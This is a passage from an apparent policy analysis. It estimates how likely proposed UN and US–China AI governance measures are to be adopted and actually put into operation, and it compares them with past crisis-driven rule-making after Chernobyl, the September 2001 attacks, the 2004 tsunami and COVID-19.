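| Specific banned uses, with US and Chinese support | 15% | 2% | 1% | A draft that both countries sponsor |
| UN treaty on civilian AI | 12% | 1% | Under 1% | An Assembly decision to open negotiations |

The second dialogue and report count as formally carried out if the dialogue is held and the report is published, and as operating if governments discuss the report at the dialogue. The panel counts as formally continuing if the Assembly renews its mandate, and as operating if it publishes an annual report in both 2028 and 2029. The best precedents for renewal are the four permanent bodies from 2005 and 2012 that began work: the Peacebuilding Commission, the Human Rights Council, the ethics office and the High-Level Political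 Forum. All four still exist, which gives 83 per cent after the correction. The estimate for renewal is slightly lower because the resolution provides only that governments "may" decide on it. The estimate for operation is reduced further because the panel has no budget.

The formal act for the common understandings is a text that governments have agreed. A summary by the co-chairs alone does not count. The understandings are in operation if the Compact review uses that text to give a named body a task and a date.

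The formal act for the US–China channel is an announcement by both governments that it is open. The channel counts as operating after a publicly confirmed alert or exercise. This second test is stricter than usual, because the two governments could use the channel for years in secret. The channel is not a UN commitment, so the UN record is of limited help in estimating follow-through.

UN incident reporting passes the first level if a UN body adopts a shared definition and invites governments to report. It counts as operating if at least 30 governments report, including the United States or China. A ban must name the use to pass the first level, and must have some procedure for checking compliance to count as operating. The treaty passes the first level with a decision to start negotiations, and counts as operating once it enters into force. The estimate for the treaty is as high as 12 per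 cent mainly because the Assembly could vote to start negotiations even if the United States objected.

### Whether AI moves too fast for these precedents

Someone could object that this method is unsuitable for AI because the precedents cover twenty years or more, while the systems governments are discussing may be out of date in one. According to the panel's own report, governments that wait for firm evidence before making rules may act too late.

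The objection is partly right, but faster change in AI raises the estimates only if it makes governments act faster. If they keep to their usual pace, faster change makes success less likely, because a promise can be obsolete before anyone carries it out. A treaty that took as long as the one on the high seas would enter into force around 2040.

Urgency has sometimes led governments to adopt binding rules quickly. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments wrote a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to act against the financing of terrorism.

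| Shock | Fast response | Harder task | Result of the harder task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Duty to notify other countries: 5 months | Binding rules on reactor safety | Adopted in 1994, and reliant on national reports and peer review |
| September 2001 attacks | Security Council order on terrorist finance: 17 days | Comprehensive terrorism convention | Still unfinished |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Promise of worldwide early warning: 9 months | A system that covers everyone | A new plan in 2022, due in 2027 |
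| COVID-19, 2020 | Decision to negotiate a treaty: almost 2 years | Sharing samples and vaccines | Still unfinished |

These cases are famous, and nobody has counted the emergencies after which governments did nothing, so the sample probably makes urgency seem more helpful than it is. In these cases, governments moved fastest when they only had to share information or when the Security Council's permanent members all wanted the same thing. They were slow whenever any of them had to accept inspections, give up an advantage or settle a disputed definition.

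Events in 2026 have followed this pattern so far. Within about two months of the breach at Hugging Face, the panel had published its brief, the Security Council had met, and the United States and China had announced a notification channel. Six weeks later, the channel was still only a plan, and the two countries' leaders were publicly disagreeing about global rules.

The estimates above already allow for some urgency, mainly those for the incident channel and UN reporting. If an AI system caused many deaths or shut down essential services in several countries, the estimate for adopting a UN reporting scheme should rise from 35 to perhaps 60 per cent, and the estimate for opening treaty talks from 12 to about 25 per cent. The chance of a treaty being in force by September 2029 would still be only 2 or 3 per cent.
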